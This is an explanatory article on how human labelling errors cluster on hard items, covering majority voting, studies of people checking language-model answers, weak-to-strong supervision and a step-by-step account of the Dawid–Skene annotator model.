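# How human labelling errors depend on item difficulty, and the statistical models that describe them

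## Labelling errors, average accuracy and item difficulty

A labelling error is a wrong answer from someone whose job is to sort or judge data. In machine learning, people label images, sentences or chatbot replies, and a model learns to reproduce those labels. People also label many of the test sets that developers use to evaluate finished models. Annotators make more mistakes on hard items than on easy ones, so average accuracy alone does not show where the mistakes are.

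An *item* is one thing to label or judge, such as an X-ray, an exam question or a model's answer. An *annotator* is whoever gives the label, usually a person but possibly a model. The *true label* is the correct answer, which may be unknown. An annotator's *error rate* is the share of items on which their label differs from the true one, and their accuracy is the share on which the two match. To compute either figure, researchers need a stand-in for the true label. In radiology the stand-in is expert opinion, according to the review *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, so an error there means a substantial departure from what other specialists see in the film.

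*Difficulty* here means how hard an item is for human annotators, since a problem that defeats a person may be easy for a machine. *Controlling item difficulty for automatic vocabulary question generation* gives the two usual definitions. Classical test theory uses the share of people who answer correctly, so a question that eight of ten test takers get right has an index of 0.8. Awkwardly, a higher number means an easier question. Item response theory puts people and questions on one scale and defines a question's difficulty as the level of ability at which half the test takers succeed. This definition works as stated where blind guessing rarely gives the right answer. Both definitions depend on how often people are right, not on how much effort the question takes or how hard it feels.

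Difficulty is only one source of error. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat an annotator's error as the sum of three parts, which come from the item, the annotator and the moment. A blurred or half-hidden object in a photograph is hard for everybody to label. An annotator without medical training may reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, and reject it again a week later. Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is may still click the wrong button when tired. *Uniform noise* is the special case in which the item's part is zero, so errors are equally likely on every item. With *difficulty-dependent error*, the chance of a mistake rises as the item gets harder.

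### Two annotators with the same accuracy

Suppose a batch of 100 items contains 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones, each with two possible answers. The first annotator is right 85% of the time on both easy and hard items. The second is right 95% of the time on the easy items and 45% on the hard ones. The expected counts are as follows.

| | 80 easy items | 20 hard items | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator, right | 68 | 17 | 85 |
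| First annotator, wrong | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Second annotator, right | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Second annotator, wrong | 4 | 11 | 15 |

The two annotators make the same total number of mistakes, but the second makes 11 of 15 on a fifth of the items, and is wrong on those items more often than a coin toss would be. A *below-chance item* is one that the typical annotator gets wrong more often than a random guesser would. Ordinary items can be below-chance. It is enough that the wrong answer looks better than the right one, as when a lying witness seems honest.

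The two annotators' shared accuracy of 85% also depends on the batch. The second annotator would score 95% on a batch of only easy items and 70% on one with equal numbers of easy and hard items, while the first would score 85% on both. Radiology has a rough parallel. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives an error rate of 33% on films that contain an abnormality and about 4% across ordinary practice, where many films are normal. Another review, *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, gives 3–5% for day-to-day work and about 30% for retrospective studies. These figures come from different studies that define error differently, so the mix of films probably explains only part of the gap.

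The usual remedy for unreliable annotators is to ask several and take the *majority vote*, the label that most of them chose. The mathematical argument for this dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing between two answers. If every member is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

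A majority vote of three annotators like the first one is right about 94% of the time, and a vote of eleven is right 99.7% of the time. Three annotators like the second one reach only 88%, even if they label every item independently. Voting raises their accuracy on the easy items from 95% to 99% but lowers it on the hard items from 45% to 43%. With eleven voters, accuracy on the hard items drops to 37% and overall accuracy falls to 87%. As the panel grows further, overall accuracy falls towards 80%, because the majority is almost always right on the easy items and wrong on the hard ones.

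The second group's result doesn't contradict Condorcet's theorem, because the group breaks the theorem's assumptions. Which assumption it breaks depends on how the group is described. On any given item the votes are independent, but on the hard items each voter is right less than half the time. Over the whole batch, each voter is right well over half the time, but their errors are correlated. If one annotator has missed an item, the chance that another has missed it too rises from 15% to 42%, because a miss is a sign that the item is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats this as a fundamental tension in the subject. A person can be right on most tasks overall but wrong on most of the confusing ones, and the more specifically the task is described in order to make the votes independent, the more likely it is that the voters are incompetent at the task as described.

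Agreement between annotators is therefore weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems. In the example, two annotators of the first kind agree on a wrong label for about 2% of items, and two of the second kind do so for about 6%. Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* mentions a real project to mark names in text, in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-identify names and so agreed on wrong labels.

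### Errors and legitimate disagreement

So far every item has had one right answer, but many labelling tasks are not like that. One person may find the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another does not. Each would give the same answer next month, and it is hard to say that either has made a mistake. Radiologists make a similar distinction between disagreement and error for reports that do have a right answer. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* explains that a discrepancy is any difference between two readings, and that it is an error only when one of them is wrong by an appropriate reference standard.

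In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement by experiment. Their task was natural language inference, in which an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four saw all the reasons, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it. They counted it as valid if at least one of those annotators stood by their reason, even when others had chosen a different label.

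By this test, 188 of the 500 items contained at least one error. This share doesn't generalize to ordinary data, because the researchers drew the items from a collection already chosen for disagreement. One item paired the statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the statement gives no upper limit, and they kept that answer. A third chose "contradiction" but later withdrew the reason for it, so the label counts as an error, even though two of the other annotators accepted that reason. Even when annotators explain their labels in writing and review them, whether a label is a mistake or a defensible reading depends on who judges it.

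In the same data, legitimate disagreement can easily be mistaken for difficulty. Chew and colleagues reanalysed the data using two standards of truth. When they took the consensus label as correct, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label. When they took each annotator's own later judgement as correct, ambiguous items had about 0.7 times the odds of error of the other items. The ninefold figure needs some care, because the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, and items that divide annotators will naturally have more labels that differ from the consensus. Still, the reversal is hard to explain if the ambiguous items were simply difficult. On the whole, Chew and colleagues think that stable differences between people describe this dataset better than a single truth that some of them missed, though the evidence from four annotators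 is thin.

When labels express preferences, error may explain only a small share of the disagreement between annotators. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two public collections of human judgements on chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases. Treating all disagreement as error would erase real differences in what people value.

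From here on, "error" means that an item has a right answer and the annotator gave a different one. Most questions about diagnoses, mathematical solutions and whether a program does what its user asked have right answers, unlike most questions of taste and value.

### Where the question comes from

The problem first arose in test theory. Alfred Binet's intelligence tests, at the start of the twentieth century, relied on questions differing systematically in difficulty. *Binet's Error* points out that measuring intelligence would be impossible without that regularity. Psychometricians have used probability models of how people answer questions since the 1950s. They had a great advantage over later researchers because the examiner has the answer key, and the unknown quantity is the test-taker's ability.

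In medicine the correct answer is often unknown. From the late 1940s the radiologist L. H. Garland documented how often experienced readers missed abnormalities that were visible on the film, while his colleagues blamed such differences on ignorance, negligence or poor images. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rate of each observer who contributes to a patient's record even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method became the standard model of annotators, and it treats all items with the same true label as equally difficult.

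Crowdsourcing, or collecting labels from many people who each do part of the work, brought the statistical models into machine learning. Passonneau and Carpenter gathered labels for word meanings from up to 25 online workers per item, at less than half the cost of trained annotators, and used Dawid and Skene's model to combine them. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) treated professionals as a crowd, reanalysing thousands of dental X-rays that the same five dentists had each checked for early decay, with surprisingly little agreement. Han and colleagues call the assumption that every item is equally difficult "typically erroneous", and their model combines Dawid and Skene's approach with the item difficulties used in educational testing.

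### Weak supervisors and strong students

The newest setting is AI oversight. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The people are the annotators and the answers are the items. The source of labels used to train or check a model is called a *supervisor*. The arrangement works as long as the supervisor can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reader could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request.

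Their paper introduced a way to study this situation before it arises. A small model, the *weak supervisor*, labels a set of items, and a much more capable model, the *strong student*, trains on those labels. The researchers compare the student with the supervisor and with a copy of the student trained on true labels. Students were usually more accurate than their supervisors, even though the labels they trained on included the supervisors' mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically closed half the gap between the weak model's accuracy and that of GPT-4 trained on true labels. On the task closest to real human feedback, predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap.

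Average accuracy is a poor guide to what the student will learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple class of learners. They give an example with two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether it can represent, and so copy, the larger part of the supervisors' error. Their theory does not involve item difficulty, but average error fails to distinguish the supervisors in the two cases, just as it fails to distinguish the two annotators above. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead ask which individual weak labels are reliable enough to train on.

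A supervisor weaker than its student is likely to fail on the items that are hardest to judge, where oversight may matter most. Burns and colleagues note that the errors in their weak labels vary from item to item in this way, and that such errors are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. They also warn that small models' mistakes may differ in kind from those people will make when supervising a model more capable than themselves.

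## How human error changes as items get harder

To test whether people make more mistakes on hard items, researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on those mistakes. If they call an item hard because many people got it wrong, the result is true by definition. Chew and colleagues' finding that the odds of error were nine times as high on ambiguous items partly has this weakness.

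### Measuring difficulty without counting errors

An item's difficulty can be estimated from its features. A sum gets harder with every digit that has to be carried, and an anagram with every extra letter. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) used such features to build a difficulty scale for five kinds of task. They listed candidate features for most of the tasks, asked people how hard they expected particular items to be, and kept the feature that followed those expectations most closely. They then converted each feature to a common scale from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of failures that people expect from an average person.

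| Task | Measure of difficulty | Easier example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) | 47309068053 + 95464 (65) |
| Unscramble a word | Number of letters | "efe" (18) | "elmtweoascnednkg" (97) |
| Name the largest city within some distance of another | How little known the city is | Near Toronto (92) | Near Akil (over 99) |
| Answer a multiple-choice science question | People's ratings of difficulty | Light shining through a diamond (37) | Missing reagents in a reaction (over 99) |
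| Edit or reformat a text | Length of the texts and amount of change | Extract the domain from an email address (39) | List a patient's drugs alphabetically (65) |

The scale measures how often people expect failure, which may differ from how often people fail. Most participants were non-experts, so nearly all the items in some tasks, such as the questions about cities, fall at the hard end. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also warn against reading much into small differences, because they obtained the values by fitting a curve to a sample of forecasts. Still, the scale does not draw on people's mistakes in judging a model's answers, so it can serve as an independent measure of difficulty for studying those mistakes.

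Counting features works less well when the difficulty lies in the meaning of a text. Chew and colleagues tried to predict labelling errors on their sentence pairs from sentence length, shared words and shared names, but found almost no relationship. The only feature that helped was negation. The odds of a wrong label were about a fifth higher when one sentence contained a negation and the other did not, but this effect disappeared once they accounted for ambiguity.

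The time people take is another possible measure of difficulty, but it also depends on how the problem is presented and who is answering. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took an average of 64.7 seconds to check a worked solution in plain text and 57.9 seconds to check one drawn as a diagram, although both formats showed the same kind of reasoning. People may also answer slowly because they are careful, or quickly because they have given up.

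Experts can also rate how hard the items are or try to answer them, but the measured difficulty depends on who counts as an expert, because the same item can be harder for a lawyer than for a chemist.

### Accuracy on problems of rising difficulty

The most direct measurement is to give people increasingly hard problems and mark their answers. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, did this with students and staff at a German university campus. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on a simple percentage problem to 81.0% on a right-angled triangle problem, 66.7% on a probability question and 47.8% on an optimisation problem with constraints.

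The decline is expected, but the study was a small pilot with no control group. Each of its three rounds had 21 to 36 volunteers, who were free to use ChatGPT. The first three percentages correspond exactly to 20, 17 and 14 correct answers out of 21, while the last corresponds to 11 out of 23. So the same people probably did not answer all four problems, and some of the decline could come from a change of participants.

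Confidence fell much less than accuracy. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were correct. This gap is approximate, because only people who had used ChatGPT were asked whether they believed their solution was correct, while the accuracy figure covers everyone who answered.

A larger test compares how people with different expertise answer the same questions. GPQA, by Rein and colleagues, consists of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a search engine would help little. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding cases that these experts judged faulty in hindsight. Highly skilled people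 from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

The non-experts were skilled, spent more than half an hour on the average question and could use the web freely, yet they did only nine percentage points better than guessing. Their errors are therefore hard to blame on haste or laziness. The experts' result matters just as much for anyone who relies on human labels, because even in their own field they were wrong on at least a quarter of the questions.

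Many AI developers use GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Non-experts do badly on this subset partly because questions were included only if most non-experts had failed them. An independent measure of difficulty avoids this circularity. The non-experts' 34% score on the full test was not affected by this selection.

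### Errors that depend on the image

Most labelling work is easier than graduate chemistry, and the CIFAR-10N dataset provides direct evidence of where errors fall when people label ordinary images. It is based on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, deer, truck and ship. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images, with three workers for each image, and compared the results with the official labels.

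About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. If every image had been equally likely to be mislabelled and the three workers had erred independently, roughly 22,100 images would have received at least one wrong label. The actual number was about 20,100, so the errors were concentrated on fewer images.

The error rate of majority voting is a second sign of this clustering. A vote of three can be wrong only if at least two of the labels are wrong. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the images, this would happen on about 8.3% of them, so the vote would be wrong on at most 8.3%. It was wrong on 9.03%. On about 240 images, all three workers chose the same wrong label, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake.

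Neither calculation proves that individual images differ in difficulty, because the results could also come from some classes being harder than others. Workers often confused trucks with cars, for example. If every truck were equally likely to be mistaken for a car, an annotator model could describe these errors using only the rate at which workers confuse the two classes, without a difficulty for each image.

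Wei and colleagues tested whether workers' mistakes depend on the image as well as its class. They used a neural network to sort the images in each class into five groups of similar-looking pictures, and compared the workers' mistakes across the groups. They then made the same comparison using artificial errors that depended only on the class. The artificial errors looked alike in all five groups, but the human errors differed. For example, workers made different mistakes on different kinds of deer picture.

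Wei and colleagues report a probability of about 2 in 10<sup>36</sup> that chance would produce the difference. Their test treats repeated groupings of the same images as fresh data, so this figure overstates its precision. The pattern is still clear enough to show that errors depend on what is in the image, although the images were grouped by similarity, not by measured difficulty. They attribute the errors to misleading or ambiguous pictures, which fits the clustering of errors on particular images.

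### Checking an answer instead of finding one

People who supervise an AI system often judge an existing answer, which can be much easier than producing one. Few people would quickly unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone can check its letters against "acknowledgements". For other questions, such as which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing one.

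Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues measured this in their second human study. Participants saw a task with a language model's output and said whether the output was correct, incorrect or evasive, or that they were unsure. The researchers then plotted how often participants accepted a wrong answer as correct at each level of difficulty.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found few levels of difficulty at which people rarely accepted wrong answers. Easy additions were safe, as were anagrams over a wider range of difficulty. In the other three tasks, people accepted wrong answers too often for even the easiest items to count as safe. The researchers connect the exceptions with how easy sums and anagrams are to verify.

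People's sense of difficulty also didn't stop them from approving wrong answers. The forecasts in the first study show that people can recognise hard items. In the second study, the models made more mistakes on harder items, but supervisors did not reject more answers as the items got harder, even though they knew roughly where mistakes were more likely.

The models in the study were released between 2020 and 2023 and ranged from GPT-3 to early versions of GPT-4, along with the LLaMA and BLOOM families. None could use tools or reason at length before answering, and their error rates are long out of date. The earliest models often produced text that could not pass for an answer, which a supervisor can easily reject. Later models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, more often gave plausible but wrong answers.

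In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked participants, from students to professors, to prove undergraduate-level statements with the help of a language model on a platform called CheckMate. Before starting, each participant said how confident they were of solving the problem alone. Afterwards they rated every reply from the model for helpfulness and mathematical correctness, without knowing which of three models had written it. The data cover 261 exchanges on problems drawn from a pool of 54.

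Some participants who had little confidence in solving a problem then rated a reply as completely correct when it was not. Collins and colleagues do not say in their main text how often this happened. Several participants also admitted to lazy checking. The study's correctness scores come from the people who were trying to solve the problems, so the scores are probably least reliable for the problems those people found hardest. Collins and colleagues therefore recommend having outside experts rate the exchanges again.

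Self-assessments suggest that people notice some of this difficulty. In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), an earlier report from Hümmer and colleagues' project, all 23 respondents said they could determine the answer to a simple problem independently, and 86% said they could verify an AI's answer to one. For difficult problems, the shares were 73% and 68%. If respondents understood the questions as intended, they did not think checking was easier than solving at either level. But these are the opinions of about two dozen people, and the CheckMate participants who approved wrong proofs show how inaccurate such opinions can be.

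With more recent systems, supervisors have longer records to check. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms, and logs what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people reviewing such work. With the usual wordy log, participants missed small errors that had large effects on the result. Displays that highlighted individual steps gave people useful context, but could also give them reasons to trust the agent too much. Such an error may be easy to understand once someone points it out but hard to find among many correct steps, so the difficulty of checking depends on the length and layout of the record as well as on the task.

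### When people do worse than guessing

Lack of knowledge alone can reduce accuracy only to the level of guessing, a lower limit that item response models include explicitly. Accuracy falls below that level only when something leads people towards a wrong answer.

The cognitive reflection test consists of questions designed to draw people to the same wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents. The bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the right answer is 5 cents. If people who couldn't solve the problem simply guessed, they would give many different prices. Instead, the wrong answers cluster at 10 cents because it comes to mind first and feels right, so asking more people would add more votes for it.

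A persuasive adviser can have the same effect. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered alone, then discussed the question with a language model after being told that it was usually but not always right. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand and chose each person's four so that the model had answered exactly three correctly.

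Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the model's original answers.

Participants were much less accurate than average on questions where the model's original answer was wrong. They ended up right in 72 of the 192 such cases implied by the design, or about 37%, well below the 50% expected from a coin toss. On the remaining questions, their accuracy was about 82%. The researchers counted people as right only if they gave the correct answer a probability above one half, so a few of those counted as wrong may have been exactly undecided. Even so, when the model's answer was wrong, the conversation typically led people to give that answer roughly double the odds they had before.

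The 37% would have been even lower if the model had been consistent. In 20 of the 72 successes, it happened to argue for the correct answer during the conversation, although it had chosen the wrong one earlier. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both.

Recchia and colleagues also tried a remedy in which half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. These people did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy of 73% was not reliably higher than the other group's 69%. In a second study, with longer answers to check, people did research online and became more confident in the system's answers, even when they were wrong.

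Recchia and colleagues found no significant relation between participants' accuracy on the main task and their scores on a second version of the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist tempting wrong answers to puzzles. That ability might be expected to help people resist a tempting answer from a model. Numeracy scores were weakly related to accuracy. Each person answered only four questions, so accuracy is a rough measure and the study could have missed a modest relation.

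*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar pattern on 122 items that a system had passed to people because the model's confidence in its answer was low. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's two leading candidates raised people's accuracy well above the baseline on the items the model had got right, but brought no meaningful gain on those it had got wrong. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

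Unlike the bat-and-ball question, the items in these experiments were not necessarily ones that people working alone would answer worse than chance. People were drawn to the wrong answers largely because the model suggested them. This distinction may not matter much for a supervisor, who has to judge the model's answer.

When there are many possible labels, the most common answer can be wrong even if people do far better than guessing. Wei and colleagues also relabelled CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so a random guesser would be right 1% of the time. One worker labelled each image, and about 40% of the labels differed from the official ones. For images of pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common human label was wrong. Workers labelled these images correctly much more than 1% of the time, but a vote among many workers would still tend to pick the wrong label.

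Some of the errors in this collection are open to dispute. For example, several photographs with the official label "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and many workers chose "man". Their answer correctly described the picture, and they were wrong only about which of the two subjects the label was meant to name.

### Errors on easy items

People still make errors on easy items. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues asked 125 people to check solutions to primary-school arithmetic problems and say whether each was correct and, if not, where it went wrong. Each solution had four to seven steps, and most contained a planted error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit or a missing step. When the solutions were in plain text, participants detected 73.5% of the errors.

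Nearly everyone involved could presumably do the mathematics, so most of these failures must come from reading and attention. The effect of changing the layout supports this. People detected 85.6% of the errors when the solutions appeared as interactive diagrams, with the quantities as boxes and the operations as lines between them. This layout removed almost half of the misses without making the arithmetic any simpler. Real errors may be easier or harder to spot than these planted ones. Real solutions to such problems are also rarely wrong this often, which probably makes people less watchful in practice.

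Some errors involve no misjudgement. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had correctly ended up disagreeing with the model's original answer, and found four where the person seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. These slips happened to produce correct answers. The researchers looked for slips only in this group, so four in 72 does not estimate the general rate, but these cases show that a few labels can be right or wrong by accident.

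Researchers who want to measure difficulty try to reduce errors caused by tiredness and lapses of attention. For this reason, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, had two people with relevant expertise label a small sample without a time limit. Commercial labellers usually have neither relevant expertise nor unlimited time. The workers who labelled CIFAR-10 earned a base rate of three cents for ten images, with a bonus for doing more.

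Of all human labelling errors, slips are the closest to uniform noise. Two people seldom slip on the same item, so having a second person label the items catches most slips.

### Dividing error between the item, the annotator and the moment

Chew and colleagues estimated how much the item, the annotator and the round of judgement each contribute to labelling errors. They used the sentence pairs from the VariErr experiment, which four annotators judged in two rounds. They took the consensus label as correct and fitted a model in which the odds of an error depend on all three sources. The typical error rate was 18%. The next table shows what their estimates imply when one source is one standard deviation from its average and the others are at theirs.

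| Source of variation | Error rate, favourable case | Error rate, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 10% | 32% |
| Annotator | 14% | 23% |
| Round | 15% | 22% |

By this measure, the item affects the error rate most. The error rate is three times as high on a fairly hard item as on a fairly easy one, and about two thirds higher for a poor annotator than for a good one. The effect of the round represents temporary circumstances such as tiredness, but two rounds are too few to estimate it precisely.

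The large share of error attributed to the item depends on using the consensus as the standard. When Chew and colleagues instead used each annotator's own later judgement, the differences between items almost vanished. The typical error rate was then 7%, ranging from about 2% for a careful annotator to 21% for a careless one. Whether the item or the annotator appears to be the main source of error in the same labels therefore depends on the standard used. Data with an independent answer key, like CIFAR-10N, avoid this problem, so they are stronger evidence that errors depend on the item.

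The boundary between sources of error also depends partly on how they are defined. Chew and colleagues treat missing expertise as a lasting trait of the annotator. Xu and colleagues group it with fatigue and inattention under random error, reasoning that choosing better annotators can reduce it. The GPQA results could be classified either way, or attributed to the items, because the questions the non-experts failed were hard for them but easier for people who had studied the field.

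Chew and colleagues also looked at how the annotators judged one another's reasons in the second round. In a typical case, about 90% of the judgements were favourable. It made almost no difference who had written the label, but a strict judge accepted about 77% and a lenient one about 97%. Four judges are too few to draw conclusions about people in general.

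## The Dawid–Skene model, which treats all items as equally hard

Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, the standard model of annotators, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, using only the labels that the annotators gave.

Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who read a standard form about each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before an operation on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated all the forms three times, several weeks apart, and the other four rated them once, so each patient had seven ratings. There were no known correct ratings to check these against.

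### Confusion matrices and class frequencies

The model has two sets of unknown numbers. The class frequency π<sub>k</sub> is the share of items whose true label is k. Each annotator also has a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for every true label and a column for every label the annotator might give. The entry θ<sub>j</sub>(k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives label l to an item whose true label is k, so each row adds to 1.

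In *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) refitted the model to the anaesthetists' ratings. They estimated that 37% of patients belonged in the first category, 41% in the second, 14% in the third and 7% in the fourth. When a patient truly belonged in the first category, the anaesthetist who rated every patient three times chose that category 86% of the time, the second 10% of the time, and the third and fourth 2% each. Most of the group's errors were off by one category.

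The model describes labelling as a two-stage process. Each item gets a true label at random according to the class frequencies, and each annotator then gives a label at random according to the matching row of their matrix. If y<sub>ij</sub> is the label that annotator j gave to item i, the probability of all the observed labels is

L(π, θ) = ∏<sub>i</sub> ( Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> ∏<sub>j</sub> θ<sub>j</sub>(k, y<sub>ij</sub>) )

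For one item and one possible true label k, the inner product multiplies the probabilities of the annotators' labels. The sum runs over all possible true labels because nobody knows which is correct, and the outer product combines the items. Fitting the model means finding the π and θ that maximise this probability, called the *likelihood*.

Every item with the same true label uses the same row of each worker's confusion matrix, so the model can represent that some workers often mistake trucks for cars, but not that some trucks are harder to recognise than others.

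### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

If the true labels were known, anyone could fill in the matrices by counting. If the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between these two calculations. Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2024), in *Peerannot*, set out the steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional true label.
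2. Estimate the class frequencies and confusion matrices by counting, as if the provisional labels were correct.
3. For each item, multiply π<sub>k</sub> by the probabilities of the labels it received, for every k, and divide by the total over all k. The results are the new probabilities of the item's possible true labels.
4. Return to step 2, using these probabilities as fractional counts, and stop when the likelihood no longer rises.

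As a small invented example, suppose three dentists examine 20 X-rays for decay.

| First dentist | Second dentist | Third dentist | Number of X-rays | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | Decay | Decay | 2 | Decay |
| Decay | Decay | Healthy | 3 | Decay |
| Decay | Healthy | Decay | 3 | Decay |
| Decay | Healthy | Healthy | 1 | Healthy |
| Healthy | Healthy | Healthy | 11 | Healthy |

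The majority vote gives 8 X-rays with decay and 12 without, so the estimated class frequencies are 0.4 and 0.6. Judged by these provisional labels, the first dentist found all 8 cases of decay and wrongly reported decay in one of the other 12 X-rays. The second and third dentists each found 5 of the 8 cases and raised no false alarms.

Now take the one X-ray on which only the first dentist saw decay. If the tooth is decayed, the calculation in step 3 gives 0.4 × 1 × 3/8 × 3/8 = 0.056. If it is healthy, the result is 0.6 × 1/12 × 1 × 1 = 0.050. The probability of decay is therefore 0.056 / (0.056 + 0.050), or about 53%. Decay is now more probable than not, even though only one dentist saw it, because the second and third dentists often miss decay and so their "healthy" labels are weak evidence.

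In the next round this X-ray counts as 53% decayed and 47% healthy. The first dentist's estimated false-alarm rate falls from 8.3% to 4.1% and the other two dentists' estimated miss rate rises from 37.5% to 41.4%, which raises the probability of decay to 76%. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", and here the probability passes 99% only in the eighth round.

The final near-certainty is based on very little data. The estimates for the other 19 X-rays never change, because the counts give some errors a probability of exactly zero. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids such extremes by adding the equivalent of about eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct, to each row of a matrix.

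The labels alone also cannot determine which of two opposite solutions is correct. The model fits equally well if "decay" and "healthy" are swapped in every estimated true label and each dentist is taken to be usually wrong. Starting from the majority vote normally leads to the solution in which most annotators are usually right. Han and colleagues instead add a constraint to their model that rules out the swapped solution.

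### Class-specific errors and careless annotators

As the dentists' example shows, the model's main advantage over a vote is that it can allow for people who tend to miss one class. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) measured this advantage in a simulation with twelve artificial annotators, two of which were wrong more often than right. The simulation lowered every annotator's accuracy by 10 percentage points on positive items and raised it by 10 points on negative ones. With three labels per item, the Dawid–Skene model recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority vote. A vote weighted by each annotator's overall reliability also recovered 79.4%, since a single weight cannot represent different error rates for the two classes.

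The Dawid–Skene model's advantage over majority vote varies across real datasets. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) compared six models with majority vote on four collections of language data. The largest came from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark how phrases in a text refer to people and things. On this collection, the Dawid–Skene model matched 94% of the experts' labels, against 88% for majority vote. On pairs of sentences where workers judged whether one implied the other, the figures were 92% and 90%. The other two collections showed practically no difference. In one of these, nearly every annotator was more than 95% accurate, which left little to correct.

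Phrase Detectives also had a few players who admitted to *spamming*, or answering without regard to the item. One of them labelled almost everything "new", meaning the first mention of something. That label is correct so often that the typical spammer was right 55% of the time, and a few did better than some honest players. Accuracy alone would therefore be a poor way to find spammers. They are easy to spot in a confusion matrix because its rows are nearly identical. The player who favoured "new" chose it at least 92% of the time whatever the true label was. An established player was correct between 72% and 96% of the time in each row, with one notable weakness, which was mistaking descriptions of a thing for first mentions.

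Spammers do little damage to the estimated labels, because a spammer's label multiplies the probability of every possible true label by about the same number, which cancels in step 3. An annotator who is reliably wrong can help. Lefort and colleagues point out that in a two-class task, the matrix of someone who always gives the opposite answer is enough to recover the right one.

### The assumption that annotators err independently

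The likelihood multiplies the annotators' probabilities together. This is valid only if, among items with the same true label, one annotator's mistake does not change the chance that another makes one, an assumption called *conditional independence*.

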